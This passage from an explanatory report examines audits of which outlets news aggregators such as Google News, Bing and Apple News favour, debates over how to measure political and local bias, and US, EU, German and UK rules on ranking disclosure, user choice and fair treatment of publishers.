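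Newer studies suggest the pattern has lasted. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier audits and concludes that a small number of popular outlets dominate search results whatever the user's identity or settings. However, *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found that the Brazilian news magazine Veja was missing from the country's top-ranking sources despite its national importance.

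Other search engines favour different outlets. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) measured how far their rankings of sources differed, on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference was 0.59 between Google News and Bing News, and 0.31 between Bing News and DuckDuckGo News. Google favoured NPR, CNN and The Guardian, among others, while Bing strongly favoured MSN. Microsoft owns both Bing and MSN, which raises the question of whether Bing favours MSN because of that shared ownership.

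Fewer audits look at subjects. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting* compared topics in Google's results with those in the news media during the 2020 US election. The topics differed, and people could change the mix in Google's results only to a limited extent by searching for something else.

The News section of YouTube, which Google also owns, favoured creators who work mainly on YouTube over newspapers and radio stations, according to Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*. They ran more than 12,000 scripted sessions during the 2022 French presidential campaign, each starting in a fresh browser with no viewing history. Political figures from the far left and the far right were disproportionately visible. An average left-right score could miss this pattern because the two extremes would partly cancel out.

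### Local outlets

In the Apple audit, local and regional outlets supplied only 8.3% of Top Stories, half of which came from the Los Angeles Times, and none of the Trending Stories. CJR's *Apple News is excluding local newsrooms from its coveted traffic bump* (2019) describes how Apple featured a report by The Hill, a national outlet, when a federal judge in Oregon blocked a rule on abortion referrals. The Oregonian, a local newspaper, had published the story first, and The Hill linked to its report, but The Oregonian had not used the file format that Apple requires.

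The largest study of local news on Google is disputed. Lelkes, Fischer and Jaidka (2020), in *How Google is hurting local news*, describe about 96,000 Google News searches covering every US county, which returned more than 12 million results. They added "near" and the county's name to terms such as "school board" and "president". They found that local terms brought up more local outlets, but national outlets dominated the top positions. When they searched for "early voting" on 26 October 2020, the first result came from a national outlet almost 74% of the time. The number of local outlets in a county made no difference to how often a local outlet appeared.

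In *Local News in Google News* (2021), Evan Magnusson, an economist at Google writing in a personal capacity, challenged the calculations. The researchers had measured inequality between outlets with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all outlets appear equally often and close to 1 if one outlet accounts for nearly all appearances. They had pooled the results from all counties and got 0.825.

Pooling results across counties can make coverage look unequal even when outlets appear equally often within each county. Suppose that in each of 100 counties, Google shows five articles from the local newspaper and five from the same national outlet. The Gini coefficient within every county is 0. In the pooled results, the national outlet has 500 articles and each local newspaper has five, which gives a coefficient of 0.49. Pooling counts a Boston newspaper's absence from searches about Sacramento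 as unequal treatment.

| Search terms | Pooled | Average of separate counties |
|---|---|---|
| Local subjects | 0.668 | 0.289 |
| General subjects | 0.807 | 0.456 |

Magnusson's correction is persuasive, but it leaves out any outlet that never appears in a county's results. If Google showed one local newspaper and omitted three others, the county could still score 0.

Magnusson also read the study's charts as showing that at least half of the first five results were local for almost all the local terms. Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes (2022) replied to the criticism. In the figures both sides cite, local outlets seem to do reasonably well on Google when the subject is plainly local, such as a school board. They do worse on a subject like early voting, which is national news but has different rules in each state.

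In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Google News Prioritizes National Media over Local*, Lelkes says Google probably did not design its algorithm to help the New York Times over the South Jersey Times, but that the lack of intent does not make the consequences harmless.

### Counts of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

AllSides, the company that labels outlets from left to right, also audits aggregators. Its staff record the stories in sections that look the same to every user, then tally the labels of the outlets that published them. The table combines results from its audits *Google News Bias in 2026* (2026), *How Biased is Bing News?* (2026) and *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026).

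| Aggregator | Two weeks in | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | November 2025 | 73% | 25% | 1% |
| Bing News | September 2025 | 72% | 22% | 5% |
| Apple News | October 2025 | 50% | 23% | 2% |

Apple looks more balanced than it is because about a quarter of its articles came from outlets that AllSides had not rated, such as BuzzFeed. Among rated outlets, the left-leaning share was about 67%.

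AllSides reports that the left's share of Google News rose from 61% in 2022 to 73% in 2025. Some of that increase may not be real, because the latest audit covered only 218 articles, for a margin of error of about six points, and AllSides had rated more outlets by then.

The Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, has counted far more stories. L. Brent Bozell III founded it in 1987 to document liberal media bias, and right-wing foundations provide much of its money, according to Straight Arrow's *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*.

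In January 2026 the center's researchers recorded the top 20 stories on Apple News once each morning, at about 10 a.m. Eastern time at first and at 8:30 later in the month. They used AllSides's labels to classify the outlets politically. Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* reports that 440 of the 620 stories came from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist ones and none from right-leaning ones.

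In February, 400 of Apple News's 530 stories from rated outlets came from the left and eight from the right, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), published on the Media Research Center's own website. The first of the eight appeared two days after the Federal Trade Commission wrote to Apple about the issue. Moon's *60 to 1* (2026) reports that over the center's first full year of data, 4,832 of Apple's 6,849 rated stories came from left-leaning outlets and 81 from right-leaning ones. On Google News, 239 of 6,317 came from the right.

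The January total oddly includes 30 stories from The Athletic, a sports site owned by the New York Times, and 27 pieces of Apple's own content, mostly links to its podcast. But removing all 57 would lower the left's share only from 71% to 68%, even if the center had counted every one as left-leaning.

Findings about political balance depend on how outlets are labelled. One audit counted 54 Wall Street Journal articles as centrist. Tani (2026), in *Apple News' political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, criticises this label because the newspaper's opinion pages clearly lean right. Counting the articles as right-leaning would raise the right's share from zero to 9%. In 2018 a conservative writer classified 76 Google results using a chart that labelled the Journal right-leaning. According to PolitiFact, that count was the apparent source of President Trump's claim that 96%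 of Google's news about him came from left-wing outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Apple News*, which used the organisation's own labels, put 68 of 100 articles on the left and 12 on the right.

All of these labels describe outlets rather than articles, a weakness Haider et al. (2026) also point out. Seven of February's eight right-leaning stories came from Fox News, and their subjects included colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch. An outlet's label does not make a Fox News report on colon cancer conservative or an Athletic report on football left-wing. The counts therefore show whose journalism Apple promotes, which affects publishers' income and influence, but they do not measure the slant of what people read.

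The counts also cannot support all of the center's claims. In July 2026 it accused Apple and Google of hiding more than 100 critical stories about Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan. Google replied that the center had checked one account once a day, although Google News updates constantly and personalises its pages. Personalisation is a weak objection to counts of top stories, because Google says it does not tailor those to individual readers. The objection to checking once a day is stronger, because a daily sample can estimate each kind of outlet's share over a year but cannot show that a particular story never appeared.

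Apple's editors choose its Top Stories, so a count of that section measures their judgment, not an algorithm's. In October 2025, AllSides found no right-leaning outlets in Top Stories, while such outlets made up 5% of Trending Stories. AllSides says editors choose both sections, but The European Conservative's *Study Finds Big Tech News Feeds Tilt Heavily Left* reports that Apple says Trending is automatic and based on readership. Apple's account also fits the 2019 audit. If Apple is right, the automated section was slightly less lopsided than the edited one.

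### Skewed compared with what?

A count is evidence of bias only when compared with what an unbiased selection would contain. Suppose an aggregator's front page has 70 articles from left-leaning outlets and 30 from right-leaning ones. The figures below for the country's news outlets are invented and leave out centrist outlets for simplicity.

| Baseline | Left | Right | Left's share | The page's 70% looks |
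|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outlets | 200 | 200 | 50% | 20 points too far left |
| Daily readers (millions) | 9 | 11 | 45% | 25 points too far left |
| Articles published a day | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 10 points too far left |
| Articles from outlets with high reliability ratings | 2,100 | 900 | 70% | balanced |
| The same, if the aggregator also has a licence | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 10 points too far right |

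Each baseline has a weakness. Counting outlets gives a one-person website as much weight as a national newspaper. Audience share reflects readers' choices, but a page that copied it would only reinforce the popularity of large outlets. Weighting by output favors publishers that produce more, which helped RedNova rank above Reuters in 2005 and would help content farms now.

Reliability is the most defensible baseline for a service that promises accurate news. But using it shifts the dispute to the ratings, since someone who thinks NewsGuard is biased will not accept its scores as evidence that a page is balanced.

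Licences and paywalls limit what an aggregator can show, so a fair test of its ranking should consider only articles it could have used. But the aggregator helps decide which outlets it licenses articles from. Tani reports that the Daily Mail complained to British regulators that Apple had repeatedly refused to admit it to Apple News in the UK, and that Apple then reversed its decision. An audit that compared the articles Apple chose only with others from its existing partners would have missed that exclusion.

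Trielli and Diakopoulos compared Google's results with a baseline from GDELT, a database that collects articles from hundreds of thousands of sources worldwide. They ran most of their Google searches in GDELT too, and labelled outlets by whether liberal or conservative Facebook users shared them more.

| | Articles from left-leaning outlets | Articles from right-leaning outlets | Left's share of the two |
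|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Top Stories box | 3,305 | 1,028 | 76% |
| GDELT | 178,979 | 79,200 | 69% |

Google's selection was 26 points further left than an even split, but only seven points further left than what publishers had produced. The seven-point figure dates from 2017 and is uncertain because 84% of the GDELT articles came from outlets without a label. The study also could not show what caused the gap. Google may have preferred left-leaning outlets for their politics, or for traits common to large national newsrooms, such as speed or the number of sites that link to them.

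A more recent audit, *Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025), used scripted searches to study Google and Bing before the 2024 US election. Google again favoured left-leaning media, as did Bing. The searcher's location and the date had limited effects on the ordinary results. The extent of the tilt depended on whether the search was about Democrats or Republicans, so an auditor could make it look larger or smaller by choosing different search terms.

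Apple's figures are harder to explain by a lack of suitable articles, because its partners include Fox News, the New York Post, the Washington Examiner and National Review. If the editors had picked 620 stories at random from a pool in which only 1% came from right-leaning outlets, the chance of picking none from those outlets would have been about one in 500. In 2019, Fox News supplied 15.9% of Trending Stories but was not among the ten most common outlets in Top Stories. Apple's editors have evidently preferred other outlets for years.

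The counts cannot show why Apple's editors chose conservative outlets less often. They may dislike those outlets, trust their reporting less, or prefer organisations with more reporters on the big stories of the day. An auditor could test these explanations by finding events that a left-leaning and a right-leaning partner outlet both reported at about the same time, in news articles of similar length. If the two outlets also had similar reliability ratings and the editors still nearly always chose the left-leaning one, a political preference would be much harder to rule out.

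## Who can inspect or change the ranking: disclosure, user choice and law

Outsiders can count how often an aggregator shows each outlet, but the counts don't explain why it favours some over others. Companies could explain more about their choices, and some already let readers adjust the selection. Governments have begun to set rules for both disclosure and user choice.

### What services disclose

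In June 2024 Google tested a notice in Google News headed "How these stories are ranked". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News "How These Stories Are Ranked" Header* (2024), the factors it listed were quality, originality, freshness and, where settings allow, the reader's past activity and purchases. Google added that its licence agreements with publishers do not affect the ranking, but a reader's paid subscription to a publisher raises that publisher's articles.

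The notice listed originality, a factor missing from Google's longer list, but neither list gave weights. Other services disclose different parts of the process.

| Service | Sources | Ranking | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | No public list | General factors | Weights and publishers' scores |
| Kagi News | Public list, with every change | A general promise of relevance | The software that picks stories |
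| News Minimalist | Mostly bought feeds | Seven factors and at least one weight | How the ratings are now combined |
| Hacker News | Links that users submit | Basic formula | How it detects fake votes |

Critics can use Kagi's list to check whether conservative outlets are missing, but not to find out why American stories filled most of the "World" page one day. Readers can see from News Minimalist's factors why an epidemic should rank above a celebrity fight, but not whether the purchased feeds include any newspapers from Chad.

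### Does openness help manipulators?

Companies keep formulas secret partly because spammers could exploit them. Hacker News, where users vote on links, shows how this could happen. An early version of its published code ranked stories roughly like this, before penalties:

score = (points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (hours since posting + 2)^1.8

Suppose one article on Hacker News has 101 points after eight hours and a score of 0.63. A newer article has 6 points after one hour and a score of 0.50. If its author gets five friends to vote for it, its score rises to 0.87 and it moves ahead. Hacker News therefore keeps its methods for detecting such votes secret, and its moderators can also move stories.

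WorldMonitor publishes its credibility formula, including the weights. Someone who controls five other websites could use them to "confirm" a false story, which would raise an unreviewed site's score from 25 to 45, just above the farming newspaper's 44.5 in the earlier example. But this works only if WorldMonitor already collects articles from those websites, so publishing the formula is much less risky when an aggregator controls which sites it includes.

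A public source list carries a different risk. A spammer could search Kagi's list for an outlet whose web address is about to expire, buy the address and publish through the same feed. But anyone who noticed the change could report it. No such attack on Kagi seems to be publicly known, though spammers have more to gain from Google's much larger audience.

Published criteria could also help writers tailor articles to the language model that ranks them. A writer who knows that News Minimalist rewards "potential" can claim that a minor discovery may change history. In a 2023 study of AI search engines, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues found that changes such as adding quotations and statistics could make a web page up to 40% more visible in the engines' answers. They did not test news rankings, but the same changes might work there.

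Secrecy has not stopped manipulation. Spammers got false stories into Google Discover without knowing its ranking formula, presumably by trial and error. An aggregator can probably publish, at little risk, its sources, its aims and any signals that are hard to fake. The case for secrecy is stronger for signals that are easy to fake, such as clicks in the first hour.

### What readers can change

Google News and Apple News let readers follow outlets they like and hide or block others. In August 2025 Google launched Preferred Sources in the United States and India, and that December it began extending the feature worldwide. Readers pick their favourite outlets, and Google shows articles from those outlets more often in the Top Stories box when the outlets have published something relevant to the search.

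Google said in December 2025 that people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources, and that they clicked through to a site twice as often on average after choosing it. The number of sources does not show how many people use the feature. The feature also may not have caused all the extra clicks, since people may choose a site just as they are becoming more interested in it.

Google's Preferred Sources feature helps readers who think Google ranks a good outlet too low. For example, a wheat grower can add a farming newspaper. The feature does not help people discover outlets they have never heard of, and someone who picks only outlets from one political side will probably get a more one-sided page.

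In the Reuters Institute's 2023 survey, 65% of people under 35 and 55% of those 35 and over said they had tried to change which stories online platforms showed them, for instance by following, muting or blocking accounts. But such controls can be less effective than their labels suggest. In a 2022 Mozilla Foundation study of YouTube, which used data from nearly 23,000 volunteers, "Don't recommend channel" prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" only 11%. No comparable test of the controls in news aggregators seems to exist.

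News Minimalist also lets readers set a minimum significance score for the stories they see. This helps people who feel overwhelmed by news, but it does not let them change what counts as significant. Readers who disagree with the weight given to each factor need a way to change the weights. In the earlier example of the wheat fungus and the earthquake, a reader with a minimum of 5 would see only the fungus if all factors had equal weight, and only the earthquake if impact counted twice.

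Improve the News, now called Verity, gave readers sliders to ask for more left-leaning or right-leaning articles, or for more that supported or criticised the establishment. Sliders like these help readers who suspect a hidden political preference, because they can see the setting and change it. However, the sliders do not correct mistakes in how articles are labelled. There seem to be no published figures on how many people moved the sliders or whether they trusted the news more afterwards.

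### The Federal Trade Commission's letter to Apple

On 11 February 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. The Media Research Center had just reported that it found no right-leaning outlets featured on Apple News in its January count. Bloomberg Government's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) reports that Ferguson urged Cook to check whether the selection matched Apple's terms of service and, if not, to "take corrective action swiftly".

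Ferguson conceded that the FTC is not the "speech police", according to Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026). But he argued that it can still protect customers from misleading claims and omissions, even when the product is speech. The FTC's notice about the letter gives three reasons why favouring articles for their politics might break the law.

One ground is that the favouritism contradicts Apple's own terms. This looks weak. MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Apple Over News Curation* points out that the terms do not specify how Apple chooses articles, and Tani adds that Apple does not promise any particular results.

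Another argument is that readers reasonably expect neutrality, so hiding the favouritism misleads them. The FTC would need evidence of what readers expect. The 2018 Gallup/Knight survey is old and did not ask about Apple News, but it suggests that many Americans do not expect internet companies to be neutral.

The remaining ground is that the favouritism causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, notes that Apple News carries Fox News and lets users choose outlets. This is only a partial answer, because following Fox News does not change what Apple's editors put in Top Stories. But readers can also restrict the app to outlets they follow, or use a different app.

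Without changing any headlines, Apple could answer much of the complaint about terms and expectations by stating clearly that its editors choose the top stories and do not aim for political balance.

The main legal objection is that the US First Amendment protects editorial choices. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told MediaPost that action against Apple would likely be unconstitutional. She cited a 1974 Supreme Court ruling that struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to publish politicians' speech. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that aggregators have the same protection as organisations that report news. In 2024 the Supreme Court also recognised social media companies' right to control the content on their platforms.

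Ferguson replies that he wants honesty rather than balance. That distinction would matter if Apple had advertised equal treatment of left and right. Without such a promise, the FTC would have to show that Apple chose articles for their politics, which is hard to do without judging the articles. The agency refused to judge news content in 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn.org complained about Fox News's slogan "fair and balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, said that was a task for the American people. Ruane argues that even Ferguson's letter may be unlawful if it was meant to pressure Apple into publishing particular material.

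Apple did not respond to requests for comment from Fox News or Semafor, and Tani found few signs of alarm inside the company. A right-leaning outlet appeared in the Media Research Center's count two days after the letter, but the timing alone does not show that the letter caused this.

The dispute continued after John Ternus replaced Cook on 1 September. The Media Research Center found only three stories from right-leaning outlets in that month's morning feeds, according to WFMD's *Apple News ‘even more politically lopsided’ under new CEO John Ternus* (2026). Cornelio's *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (2026) reports that on 30 November Bozell sent Ferguson a four-page letter asking him to investigate further. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) argues that the center's research methods create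 the imbalance. The FTC does not appear to have announced a case against Apple by early December.

The letter addresses conservatives' complaint that Apple hides a political preference, but not false articles or the choice of subjects. If Apple changed its selection to satisfy a government official, other readers would have a new reason to distrust it.

### Disclosure and choice under European law

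The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to explain their ranking and, in some cases, to offer an alternative. Under Article 27, an online platform must state the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms, in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. If the platform offers several ways to rank, readers must be able to switch between them easily.

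Article 38 adds a duty for services that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that is not based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

These rules do not apply equally to all news aggregators. The Commission's first list of very large services, in April 2023, included Google Search but not Google News or Apple News. Article 27 covers services that store and spread information at a user's request. That arguably describes an app where publishers upload articles better than one that collects feeds itself. Article 19 exempts most small companies from Article 27.

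The option without profiling that Article 38 requires helps people who worry about filter bubbles or about companies tracking them. But the audits found that personalisation had fairly small effects on Google's news results, while a few outlets dominated the results that everyone saw. Turning off profiling does not stop those outlets from dominating, so Article 38 seems to address the smaller problem.

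Article 40 may be more useful for outside inspection. Regulators can ask very large services to explain how their algorithms work. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to study risks to society, including risks to media pluralism. The data need not become public, which avoids much of the trade-off between openness and manipulation, but ordinary readers have to trust the researchers and regulators.

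The European Media Freedom Act, which has largely applied since August 2025, protects publishers. Under Article 18, a media outlet can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent, discloses its owners, follows recognised editorial standards and does not publish AI-generated content without human review. Before the platform removes the outlet's content or makes it less visible for breaking the platform's terms, it must normally explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply.

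This helps publishers who fear arbitrary removal and, indirectly, readers who suspect censorship. But the article covers very large platforms, not search engines, and does not apply when an ordinary ranking formula puts an outlet low on the page. Article 20, which applies from May 2027, gives people a right to change the default settings on devices and interfaces that control access to media services. It concerns television and radio programmes, so it will not help someone rearrange a page of news articles.

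### Germany's duties for media intermediaries

Germany's State Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, defines a media intermediary as an online service that collects, selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into a package of its own. Separate rules cover services that offer such a package. The main duties do not apply to intermediaries with fewer than one million monthly users in Germany.

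Section 93 requires an intermediary to disclose what determines whether it includes content and keeps it available. It must also disclose its main criteria for selecting and presenting content, how it weights them and, in understandable language, how its algorithms work. This requires more detail than Google's general list of factors gives, though an intermediary might argue that it can describe the weighting in words without giving numbers.

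Under Section 94, an intermediary with especially strong influence over the visibility of journalism may not discriminate against particular outlets. It may not systematically depart from its published criteria without good reason, or use criteria that unfairly hold an outlet back. Normally only an affected publisher can complain, not a reader who thinks the page is slanted.

The media regulator for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein applied this rule to Google in 2021. Google had given information from the German health ministry's website special prominence in searches about illnesses, and the regulator ruled that this discriminated against other health publishers. The law can therefore deal with favouritism towards one identifiable source, but it is harder to apply to a formula that treats every outlet alike and still favours large newsrooms.

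The treaty may also conflict with EU law. When Germany submitted it for review in 2020, the European Commission questioned whether Germany could impose such duties on companies based in other EU countries.

### The European case about demoted publishers

In November 2025 the Commission opened a case about how Google treats news publishers in search results. The case concerns the site reputation abuse policy that Google introduced in March 2024. The policy targets material from other companies that a website publishes to take advantage of its good standing in search, such as a page of discount codes on a newspaper's site. Publishers complained that it penalized ordinary sponsored content and product reviews that help pay for journalism.

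The Commission is examining whether this breaks the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest technology companies. Article 6(5) requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking, and Article 6(12) requires that businesses get access to search engines on fair terms. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

On 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying manual demotions under its site reputation policy to searches in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, in an attempt to settle the case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). It may instead rank the affected section separately from the rest of the site (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*). The same page can therefore rank differently in Germany and the United States.

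The formula in Google's source-rank patent shows why publishers might still lose visibility. Suppose a newspaper's discount page has an initial score of 0.70 and benefits from the newspaper's source rank of 0.90. Its new score is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.74. If Google separates the page from the newspaper and gives it a source rank of 0.20, the score falls to 0.60. A competitor with 0.65 now ranks above the page, even though Google has not penalised it.

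Publishers who disagree with a decision can still ask Google to reconsider, and eligible ones can now go to mediation afterwards. Google says it remains concerned that applying the law too broadly could stop it from fighting real spam. Its other spam rules still apply in Europe, including those it used against machine-written sites in France that November.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a final decision in this case by early December 2026. In a separate ruling in July, the Commission found that Google favoured its own services, such as flight and shopping comparison, over those of competitors (*Commission Implementing Decision*, 2026).

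The case about publishers addresses their fear that Google can cut off their income without a fair hearing. It does not concern whether Google's top stories are accurate, important or politically balanced, though better income may support good journalism. Readers may even find it harder to recognise paid material if more of it appears under a trusted newspaper's name.

### The UK's fair ranking requirement

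In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allowed the CMA to set special rules for the company. It imposed a fair ranking requirement on 17 June 2026, and Google has until 17 December to comply.

The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has other contracts with it, has exercised legal rights against it, or has kept its content out of Google's AI features. It must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent competitors, with a limited exception for testing new features.

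The rules cover the Top Stories box and Google Discover, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*. The notes do not mention the separate Google News app.

Google must also warn publishers before it makes major changes. It must give 30 business days' notice if publishers could do something specific to reduce the effect, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. If Google decided to rank slow-loading pages lower, for example, the farming newspaper would have about six weeks to make its website faster.

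The CMA addresses the risk of manipulation by requiring Google to explain the purpose of a change but not the signals behind it. For example, Google might have to announce that it will favour original reporting, but not that its software counts names that did not appear in earlier articles. It can also withhold information that would help people manipulate the results. This is a sensible compromise, but publishers cannot check whether the hidden signal measures originality.

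Google must pass complaints to the CMA if at least 50 publishers report harmful side effects within 30 business days of a change taking effect. Separate newspapers with the same owner count as separate publishers, so one large group could reach 50 by itself. A complaint does not count if it concerns only one publisher losing position to another. Publishers who challenge a manual penalty should normally get a proper answer within 14 business days. Those Google has manually excluded from search must have access to a dispute settlement process.

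The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) describes a related requirement from 3 June that gives publishers more control over how Google's AI uses their work. Google must also take reasonable steps to credit them clearly and accurately. That should help when an AI summary names the wrong newspaper, but a correctly credited summary can still contain a false statement.

The fair ranking rules mainly address the suspicion that Google rewards its business partners or punishes publishers who challenge it. They do not require political balance or set a standard for which stories matter. A formula that gives extra weight to outlets with many journalists and bureaus could well count as objective and non-discriminatory, even though it would still rank the farming newspaper below the broadcaster that rewrote its report.
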